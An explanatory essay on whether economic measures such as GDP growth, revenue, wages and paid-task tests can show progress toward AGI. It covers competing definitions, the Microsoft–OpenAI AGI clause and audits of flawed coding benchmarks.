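# Economic impact as a test of progress toward AGI

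## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive work, roughly the work that someone can do at a desk. Companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about when they will succeed and what would show that they had. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Satya Nadella* that the real benchmark is a world economy growing by 10% a year. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had already argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, is a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive.

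Nadella was talking about what ought to impress people, and Kokotajlo about what to watch if you want to know how much time is left, so they do not quite contradict each other. Much of the wider argument is also between people addressing different questions, because the phrase "economic impact is the test of AGI" covers three different claims.

### Three claims in one phrase

On one reading, AGI is defined by economic impact. An AI system that does most of the economy's paid work, earns a stated sum, or lifts growth to a stated rate is then AGI by definition. On a second reading, AGI is a matter of what a system can do, and economic results are evidence of how close it is, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A third reading mostly sets AGI aside and holds that what matters is the effect on output, jobs and living standards, whatever anyone calls the software.

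A person can hold one of these views and reject the other two. Suppose a company builds a system that does desk work as well as good professionals in every trial, but the law forbids firms to rely on it, almost nobody has bought it, and GDP has not changed.

- A contract lawyer accepts only the definition. Her contract says that AGI exists when AI earns a certain sum, it has not, and so there is no AGI. She does not think that this year's takings show how close the day is, since one change in the law could bring in all the money at once. And what worries her most is military use, which never passes through a market.
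- A safety researcher accepts only the evidence. To him AGI is a set of mental abilities. He watches sales because customers are harder to fool than examiners, and firms that could lobby for an exemption have not bothered, so he suspects that the trials missed something. What he cares about is whether people can keep such a system under control.
- A labour minister accepts only the importance. She plans for jobs and output. She is happy to grant that the system may already be AGI, and flat GDP tells her nothing either way, because her own government's law keeps the thing out of the market.

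The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are close to the minister in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They focus on AI's impacts, and they think a system could meet a fair definition of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks. Nadella leans the same way. At Davos, he wanted people to judge AI by productivity, healthcare and growth rather than by the sophistication of models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nadella Warns AI Boom Risks Becoming a Bubble Without Broad Adoption*. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) are closer to the lawyer in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind. Imas says the project defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how they transform the economy. He also thinks that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy looks almost unchanged, so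 he does not take a lack of economic change as proof that AI is weak.

These claims need to be kept separate because an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. GDP lags behind technology, which is a serious problem for someone who uses GDP as evidence of AGI, but for someone who defines AGI by GDP it only means a longer wait. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that people defend "AGI is here" and "AGI is decades away" from overlapping evidence, as one would expect if the disagreement were partly about words. But definitions don't explain all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human staff revised, finds that even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with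 the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the tools for it, whether or not anyone uses the system. Following work at DeepMind, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* divides capability into how many tasks a system can do and how well it does each. Chess programs are superb at one task, but a general system must do many tasks well. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

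Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms and households, including the reorganisation this requires. The distinction between capability and diffusion is central to many definitions of AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to Mark Gubrud in 1997, who wrote of systems "usable in essentially any phase" of industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. Because Gubrud wrote "usable" rather than "used", his definition requires capability but not diffusion, which might come decades later. People who want to define AI by its effect often use the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

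A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, best given as a spread of probabilities over years. It depends heavily on what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the difference in what the researchers were asked, not from any fact about AI.

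GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, and "real" GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. "Final" means that statisticians count the bread a baker sells but do not separately count the flour used to make it. A law firm's subscription to an AI model is like the flour, so it adds to GDP only to the extent that more or better legal work reaches the final buyer.

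Growth rates are also easy to misjudge. Moll and Imas (2026) point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by only 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large over the same period. At Nadella's 10%, an economy doubles in a little over seven years.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1%, and capital (machines, buildings, software) by 3%. Labour productivity has then grown by about 2%. If 60% of income goes to labour and 40% to capital, the extra hours account for 0.6 points of the growth (0.6 × 1) and the extra capital for 1.2 points (0.4 × 3). The remaining 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity. This remainder includes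 better management, busier factories and measurement errors as well as the technological progress that many people take it to represent. Data centres count as capital, so a country that builds many of them can raise its output per hour without any gain in total factor productivity.

### From a capable system to a published statistic

Several steps lie between an AI system being able to do a task, such as one in an insurer's claims department, and the effect appearing in official economic statistics.

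1. A system can do the task. In a trial it reads a claim for storm damage and reaches the decision that an experienced adjuster would reach.
2. A product does it reliably. It still gets the answer right on the ten-thousandth claim, with a blurred photograph and a policy from 1987, inside the insurer's own software, and somebody answers for its mistakes.
3. Firms buy it, which means that the price is right, the regulator allows it and the managers trust it.
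4. Firms reorganise. The insurer stops passing every file across three desks, an arrangement that made sense when people had to read it.
5. Output rises. The department settles more claims per hour, or the staff it no longer needs go and produce something else that people want.
6. Statistics record the rise. Officials collect the figures and separate the change in quantity and quality from the change in price.

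Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Suppose that AI can do 60% of the tasks in an economy, that products do half of those reliably, that firms with half the workforce buy them, and that half of the buyers reorganise enough to benefit. Then AI has changed how people do 7.5% of the economy's tasks (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the share in this invented example rose to 15%, the cause could be better AI or twice as many buyers of the same AI, and we couldn't tell which from the total alone.

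People who work with large firms pay the most attention to reorganisation. When Patel asked how fast companies would deploy working agents, Nadella said the real issue is changing management and processes. He recalled how a multinational made its forecasts before email and spreadsheets, by circulating faxes and interoffice memos. Narayanan and Kapoor add that staff need training and that laws and norms develop slowly. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity and computing.

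AI systems could do some of the later steps themselves. A system that could run a department, or coordinate a thousand copies of itself, would do some of the reorganising. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) builds a theoretical model around this idea. It argues that AI systems are beginning to match people in many domains but are still fairly poor at coordinating, which helps to explain how capability can rise quickly while the economy changes little. In the model, further gains in coordination can push the economy past a threshold and change it suddenly. Whether diffusion must go at human speed therefore depends partly on AI capability, and this is one of the main points on which the two camps differ.

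The last step involves more than bookkeeping. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that real GDP tracks prosperity when one compares countries in the same year, or one country across the decades. He denies that it does so reliably across different possible futures, which is the comparison an AI forecaster needs. Economists can also model the whole chain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where they calculate GDP, wages and unemployment from assumed paths of AI capability. Such a model makes every assumption visible, but it cannot show that the assumptions are right.

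### Five economic tests

An economic test is any rule for judging progress toward AGI by an economic result. Five such tests recur, and they apply at different points on the chain.

| Test | What an observer counts | Place on the chain | What it depends on besides capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks | Commissioned jobs that AI completes to a client's standard | Ability and reliability | The choice of tasks, the strictness of the client, the amount of human help |
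| Revenue | Money that customers pay AI companies | Purchase | Also prices, competition, regulation, and buyers' hopes |
| Wages and jobs | Pay and employment in the occupations that AI could do | Reorganisation | Also labour law, demand for the product, interest rates |
| Productivity | Real output per hour, or total factor productivity | Output | Also investment, management, the business cycle |
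| GDP growth | Growth in the real output of a country or the world | Recorded output | Also population, energy, trade, and how statisticians treat new products |

Tests later in the table generally require more to go right before AI capability affects their results, and more things unrelated to AI can change those results. The order is rough. For example, firms may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year.

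Tests based on paid work can come very close to measuring capability. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in which an agent passes if it does a job and ends up hired without revealing that it is an AI. An employer who believes the candidate is a person does not hesitate over liability, custom or distrust of software, so most of the obstacles to buying AI do not affect the result. But the test captures only one employer's judgment of one job, and AGI is supposed to be general.

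Revenue is an appealing measure because it reflects what people actually paid. Kokotajlo, who doubts GDP as a measure, grants that the market value of the leading AI projects, a figure related to revenue, would be a significantly better proxy than GDP. But a price war can hold revenue down while use grows rapidly, and a fad can push revenue up.

Wages are also a flawed test because there is no agreement on whether AGI would raise or lower them. METR's briefing leaves open whether AGI would depress wages, since that depends on adoption, regulation and whether demand for human labour holds up. Imas expects the effect to appear in wages before employment or market structure. Anyone who proposes wages as a test therefore has to say beforehand whether a rise or a fall would count as progress.

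### When is such a test valid?

A valid test rarely gives a positive result when the thing it tests for is absent, and rarely gives a negative result when that thing is present. A test can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast will miss very few fires, but it will give many false alarms. An insurer's record of burnt-down houses contains hardly any false alarms, but it comes too late to warn the people inside.

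The choice of threshold affects which error is more likely. If the test requires an extra half point of productivity growth in one country, a recovery from recession could meet it without any help from AI. World growth of 10% for several years would be very hard to explain without an enormously powerful technology, so a test requiring it is unlikely to give a false pass, but it could miss real progress. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion of capabilities is already under way, yet they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. If they are right, a test set at 10% would keep failing for a decade or more even as AI became very capable.

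Validity in this sense matters only to people who treat economic results as evidence of progress toward AGI. People who define AGI as 10% growth have a test that is correct by definition, but they learn nothing about the machines by defining it that way. People who care about growth for its own sake do not need it to track AGI.

A measure can be a good test of whether AGI has arrived without being a good test of progress toward it. A test of arrival only has to cross its threshold at about the right time, while a test of progress has to change beforehand, by amounts that bear some relation to the distance left. A measure that stayed flat for twenty years and then jumped in the year AGI arrived would be a valid test of arrival but would give forecasters no warning.

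## How do definitions of AGI decide what economic data can show?

If a company announces AGI and productivity is still growing at its old slow rate five years later, that could undermine the company's claim or be irrelevant to it, depending on what the company meant by AGI. Some definitions refer only to a system's abilities. Others refer to paid work, or to profits and growth that must actually have happened, and one refers to the growth that would happen if people used the system.

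### Ability alone

*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), grades AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025), and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. According to Jasmine Sun's history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*, the DeepMind team thinks most modern ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level.

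A system can qualify as Competent AGI without being used. According to the news site The Decoder, it only has to be shown to be able to do the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of the workplace. Flat productivity therefore cannot refute a claim to Competent AGI. It is still weak evidence against one, because the tasks are supposed to be things that people value, and someone should be willing to pay for a system that does most of them as well as a typical professional.

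*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) ties AGI to the economy even more loosely. It defines AGI as an AI that can think at least as well, and across as wide a range, as a well-educated adult. Based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, it splits cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

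Equal weighting makes sense for describing a mind, but employers don't weight abilities equally. A system could score 90% while retaining nothing from one day to the next, and an office worker with the same problem would be very hard to employ. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, say that they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", that they leave out specialised know-how, and that their score does not directly predict automation. So it would be unfair to treat flat productivity as evidence against a high score.

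DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also separates cognitive ability from economic impact. It proposes testing AI on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It recommends separate trials in real workflows for deciding whether to deploy a system and for predicting its economic impact. Its comparison group is also less demanding than the skilled adults in "Levels of AGI". The median adult with a secondary education would do badly at drafting a merger agreement, so a system that did better might still be no use to a law firm.

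These definitions also set no limit on price. A system that drafted contracts as well as the median lawyer would meet the Competent standard for that task even if it cost $5,000 an hour and hardly anyone bought it. Productivity could stay flat simply because the AI was too expensive.

### Ability at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed an "employment test", quoted by Sun, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson's test has the advantage of measuring progress toward AGI as well as its arrival, because it gives a number at every stage.

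Under the charter's wording, people can disagree even about a system that everyone can try. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, met OpenAI's definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that it did not, because people do useful mental work that the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

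Part of the trouble is that "outperform" is ambiguous. Flat productivity refutes the claim that AI outperforms people if the word means doing better in actual jobs across most of the economy, but it is only evidence against the claim if the word means that AI would do better given the chance.

What counts as "economically valuable" also changes as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that automation lowers the value of the tasks it takes over, and that people then move to other tasks. As an invented example, suppose people spend $100 on work, including $60 on tasks that AI learns to do better than anyone. If the price of those tasks falls by 90% and people buy twice as much of them, spending on them drops to $12 (60 × 0.1 × 2). If total spending stays at $100, the other $88 now goes to work that people still do better. Measured by spending, the share of work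 at which AI outperforms people has fallen from 60% to 12%, although AI has got no worse. On this reading, AI would have qualified as AGI and then stopped qualifying. Avoiding this would require fixing the list of work and its prices at some date, and the charter gives no date.

### Results that have to happen

The most literal economic definition comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. METR lists it among definitions that focus on economic effects rather than capabilities. Flat productivity is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI has met it. The world economy produces something like $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 0.1% of one year's output, and the company could take many years to earn it. OpenAI might even earn it from advertisements in a popular chatbot, without changing how anyone works.

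Nadella's benchmark is much harder to satisfy by accident. Speaking to Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' self-announced AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth should too. He mentioned growth of 10%, 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, before settling on 10% for the world. He also insisted that the big winners would be the industries that use AI, rather than the technology companies, so high profits at Microsoft wouldn't meet his standard.

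METR lists 10% growth as a definition of AGI, but in the interview Nadella was proposing it as something to use in place of AGI. Under that definition, flat productivity shows that AGI has not arrived, because total output could grow by 10% a year with productivity growing at 2% only if people worked about 8% more hours every year. The definition does not help determine whether any AI could produce 10% growth.

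Transformative AI is also defined by its result. Sun reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, defines it as AI that "precipitates" the transition, though it may lack many human abilities. Transformative AI could therefore come before AGI, in the sense of AI with the full range of human abilities, or long after it. Flat productivity shows that the transition hasn't happened yet, but the system that will cause it could already exist, because the transition may come years after the system is built.

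### Results on a condition

In her forecasting work, Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so ten times as fast means about 30%, which is well above Nadella's 10% and would double the economy in less than three years.

Software can meet this definition even if GDP growth doesn't rise, because the definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, while GDP depends on how much they actually use it. If growth stays at 3%, either the software is not powerful enough or people are not using it everywhere it would be profitable, and you can't tell which from the growth figure alone.

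You need figures on use as well. If 5% of the firms that could profit from the software have adopted it, continued growth of 3% is weak evidence of what would happen if they all did. If 90% have adopted it in more than a token way and growth is still 3%, the claim that it could bring 30% growth is almost certainly false. The adoption condition therefore makes GDP uninformative while adoption is low, but the definition can still be tested once adoption is high. Until then, people who believe the claim have to explain why so many firms are passing up such large profits.

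Cotra's more recent proposal in Planned Obsolescence uses a self-sufficient AI population as its milestone instead of a growth rate. Such a population, made up of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair their own power supply, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch chips without human help.

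An AI that could run all of this would still not meet the definition if people were maintaining the power stations. Cotra counts it as an advantage that the definition requires AI to actually do the work. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, since they face little consumer regulation and like new technology, and she doubts that anything would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Someone who expects a longer delay therefore disagrees with her about what will happen, not just about how to define a term. In early 2026 she thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

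National productivity would be a crude way to detect it. A large build-out of robots and power stations would appear in GDP as investment, but schools, hospitals and restaurants could carry on as before and hold down average productivity. Counting the people still working in chip plants, mines and power stations would be a better test.

### What flat productivity tells us under each definition

In this table, "flat" means that labour productivity keeps growing at its old rate for several years after someone claims AGI or transformative AI.

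| Definition | What it requires | What flat productivity does to the claim | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Matches the median skilled adult on most tasks | Counts against it, weakly | The system should be useful, but law, price or caution may keep it out of use |
| A full score from Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | Says almost nothing | The score leaves out job know-how and does not directly predict automation |
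| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Refutes it if this means actual jobs, otherwise counts against it | The wording allows both readings |
| The reported profit threshold | About $100 billion in total profits, alongside the charter's standard | Says nothing about the profits | The sum is tiny beside world output |
| Nadella's benchmark, used as a definition | World growth of 10% a year | Refutes it | Hours worked could not plausibly rise fast enough |
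| Open Philanthropy's transformative AI | Brings about a change like the industrial revolution | Refutes the claim that the change has happened | The system responsible might already exist |
| Cotra's tenfold growth | Would bring tenfold growth if people used it wherever profitable | Says little while use is low, and counts heavily against it once use is wide | The growth depends on use |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | AI could maintain and copy itself without people | Counts against it, weakly | The necessary industry might be a small part of the economy |

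Aguilera Briones tried a similar exercise on a claim that people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but it did not hold under DeepMind's levels, the psychological approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He could not reach a verdict under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are only illustrative.

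### Do all the definitions fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no definition of AGI will serve the purpose people want the term to serve. In AI as Normal Technology, they group definitions by whether each refers to a system's internal workings, its behaviour in controlled tests, or its impact on the world.

Some definitions of AGI depend on a system's internal workings, such as whether it really understands, reasons or plans as people do, and nobody has a good way to check this. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, used behaviour as a substitute, but engineers can build machines that pass such tests without the humanlike workings the tests were supposed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI may transform the economy long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so someone who cares about the economy can leave these definitions aside.

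Definitions of AGI based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Once a benchmark defines success, developers work on beating it, and what they build may be of no use to anybody else.

More surprisingly, they object to defining AGI by its impact, even though impact is what they care about. Their example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. They say this "is a property of the state of the world" and not of an AI system. A medical researcher's job, for example, includes running large experiments on people, which society will not let AI do on its own authority. So AI cannot outperform a medical researcher, however clever it is. They call it a category error to test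 in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. They also think nobody could know whether AI met the definition until it had spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades, and by then it would be too late for the definition to give any warning.

They are right that the charter, read as a claim about actual jobs, describes the world rather than the software. But a conditional definition like Cotra's seems to avoid the objection. A poison in a locked cupboard is lethal although it has killed nobody, because "lethal" describes what the poison would do if someone drank it. Similarly, "would bring tenfold growth if people used it wherever profitable" could be a fact about the software even while nobody uses it.

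Whether a piece of software is profitable to use depends on the economy around it, including the law, insurance, the price of electricity and what other machines exist. Suppose a system reads medical scans better than radiologists do, but no insurer will cover a hospital that relies on it. Using it isn't profitable today and adds nothing to growth, but it might add a lot if insurers were willing to cover it. Cotra's condition doesn't specify which insurers to assume, or whether firms have a month or twenty years to reorganise around the system, so two people could agree on everything the software can do and still disagree about whether it meets her definition.

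A definition of AGI can specify the imagined world in which the system is judged, such as one with current law, current machinery, and five years for firms to adjust. The charge of category error then no longer applies, because the definition describes a property the system has relative to a stated environment, much as a car's top speed is relative to a road.

Finding out whether a system has that property is harder. A trial in one hospital, or in a country with permissive laws, gives some evidence long before AI has spread everywhere, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they say we would have to wait for full diffusion to learn anything. But no trial can show what happens when every firm adopts the system at once, because prices and wages would change for all of them together. Inferring from a few successful trials that the world economy would grow ten times as fast requires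 an economic model, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that model. A conditional definition survives the objection in principle, but no one can directly measure whether a system meets it.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Forecasters can work with a vague definition of AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to do the same for almost seven years, but it was harder for them because they had billions of dollars at stake.

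When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board decides when it has attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms don't cover such a system. The board could therefore free OpenAI from its obligations by declaring AGI, and OpenAI's public definition of AGI, set out in its charter, was loose enough to argue about for years.

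In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profit. Under the agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had built systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement combined this threshold with the charter's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect a profitable year until 2029, so Microsoft seemed unlikely to lose access to OpenAI's technology soon, however good the models became.

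Even this definition was less concrete than it sounds, because the reported wording refers to systems that have the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, which a company's accounts would not show. If the report is accurate, someone would still have had to judge whether the systems could earn the money before they had earned it.

During this period, Nadella told Patel that he disapproved of companies declaring their own AGI milestones. He had a commercial reason to object, since one such declaration could have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask who benefits from a definition as well as whether the definition is good. Aguilera Briones compares definitions from interested parties to a safety standard that a firm writes for itself.

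On 28 October 2025 the companies brought in outsiders. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). The announcement did not say what standard the experts would apply. It did greatly reduce what depended on their answer:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models made after AGI.
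- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or when the panel verified AGI if that came first.
- The sharing of revenue would last until the panel verified AGI.
- So would Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later they abandoned both. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

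OpenAI and Microsoft were already renegotiating their contract when they dropped the AGI clause, along with several other terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break the contract. The clause's removal is therefore not evidence that AGI is impossible to define.

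The history shows how hard it is to write a trigger that both measures AGI and settles arguments. The charter's standard is about the right thing, but OpenAI and Microsoft stood to gain from opposite readings of it. Audited profits would be easy to check, though they could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the software's capabilities. A panel can examine the software itself, but its verdict depends on who sits on it and what they think AGI means. The companies eventually used dates, which leave no room for dispute but don't depend on progress in AI. A government that wanted a tax or safety rule to begin "when AGI arrives" would face the same difficulty, and would probably do better to name a particular capability, economic result or date.

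### One survey, two dates

Definitions also affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. The term means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation, was 2116. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, according to figures cited by Aguilera Briones.

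AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone had adopted it. The gap between the dates therefore does not show how long experts expect the economy to take to adopt the technology, so it is not evidence that AGI could exist for decades without showing up in GDP.

The forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task and at every occupation should be close together. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there is little in any occupation that people could still do better. Respondents may have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, or they may have pictured a surgeon or a priest when asked about occupations and a spreadsheet when asked about tasks. Either way, a small change of wording moved the answer by more than the length of most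 people's working lives. The figures are now three years old, and AI has improved enormously since. But anyone who wants to check an AGI forecast against economic data still has to find out which question the forecaster was answering, and whether that question was about the actual use of AI.

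## Why judge AI by real work instead of benchmarks?

Most claims that AI is close to AGI rest on benchmark scores, which are quick to produce and easy to compare. People who prefer to judge AI by paid work think these scores overstate its abilities. Developers can train a model toward a test they know newspapers will report. Test questions also include all the information needed to answer them, while a real assignment may arrive with no deadline and the wrong file attached.

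Buyers also have a reason to check the result. Someone who has paid $600 for a floor plan will notice a misplaced wall. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that no company had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy. They thought AI could only handle tasks where mistakes do little harm, and booking a flight to the wrong city is an expensive mistake. Patel's argument that real AGI would earn trillions also assumes that buyers check what they pay for.

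Buyers also make mistakes, such as paying for software that doesn't work or turning down good software because they have already signed a contract with somebody else. But a developer can't get rid of these mistakes by training a model on old benchmark questions.

### A coding test that stopped working

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it was a standard measure of how well AI could program until early 2026. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The model changes the code, and then tests it hasn't seen run automatically. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

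The hidden tests turned out to be a weak point. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, a user wanted a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The programmer who added this feature wrote a function called "get_annotation", and the tests require a function with that name, but the name isn't in the bug report. A model that added the feature correctly but gave its function a different name would fail.

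That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without guessing the unstated requirements, even a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. A shortage of fair problems left to solve may partly explain why the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a small gain that could look like AI progress stalling.

Other flaws pushed scores up, because the problems and their solutions are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that setting. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems.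 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and told other developers to use a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro as well. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests again failed correct work. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks.

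These audits show that flawed benchmarks can overstate AI's ability, which is the problem people usually raise, but can also understate it, since a model that fails a broken task may have done nothing wrong. The score alone isn't enough to tell which error is larger.

Even a clean score on one kind of programming is weak evidence of ability at others. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of a second version of SWE-Bench Pro. On separate benchmarks, it scores 67% on writing tests and 57% on reorganising existing code without breaking it. A software company needs its programmers to do all of these.

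### Three proposals to test AI by employment

One alternative to benchmarks is to test whether AI can do real jobs. Nilsson's employment test, from a 2005 essay in AI Magazine, measures the fraction of human jobs that AI can do acceptably. He wanted engineers to reach a high fraction by building a general system that people could teach a new job, much as they teach a new employee, rather than by building thousands of special-purpose programs.

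Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a test in 2023 that needs no judges. An AI is given $100,000 and passes if it makes $1 million on a retail website within a few months, with very little human oversight. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, arrange shipping and run the advertising.

A bank balance is hard to dispute, but it's a noisy measure of ability. Very few competent shopkeepers could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so a system could be as good as a professional and still fail Suleyman's test. A mediocre system could also pass by luck. If 1,000 copies try, and each has a 1% chance of selling something that becomes a craze, about ten will succeed. The test also becomes harder as good systems spread, because 10,000 equally clever agents selling the same phone case will compete away one another's profits. Systems would then start to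 fail without having become less capable.

Ben Mann's 2025 hiring test comes closest to what an employer does. The employer tries out an agent for one or three months, without knowing it is a machine, and then decides whether to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This threshold depends on what employers would accept, so AI could meet it before transforming the economy.

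A month-long trial shows an employer whether a new worker learns, which no exam can do. But testing AI this way would be slow and awkward, because researchers would have to deceive hundreds of employers for months. A quicker method is to collect work that professionals have already done, give AI the same instructions, and ask people who know the field to compare the results.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, tests AI on tasks drawn from real work. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and picked the highest-earning occupations in each whose work is mostly digital. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, estate agents and industrial engineers, and their total pay is about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own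 work. A typical task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

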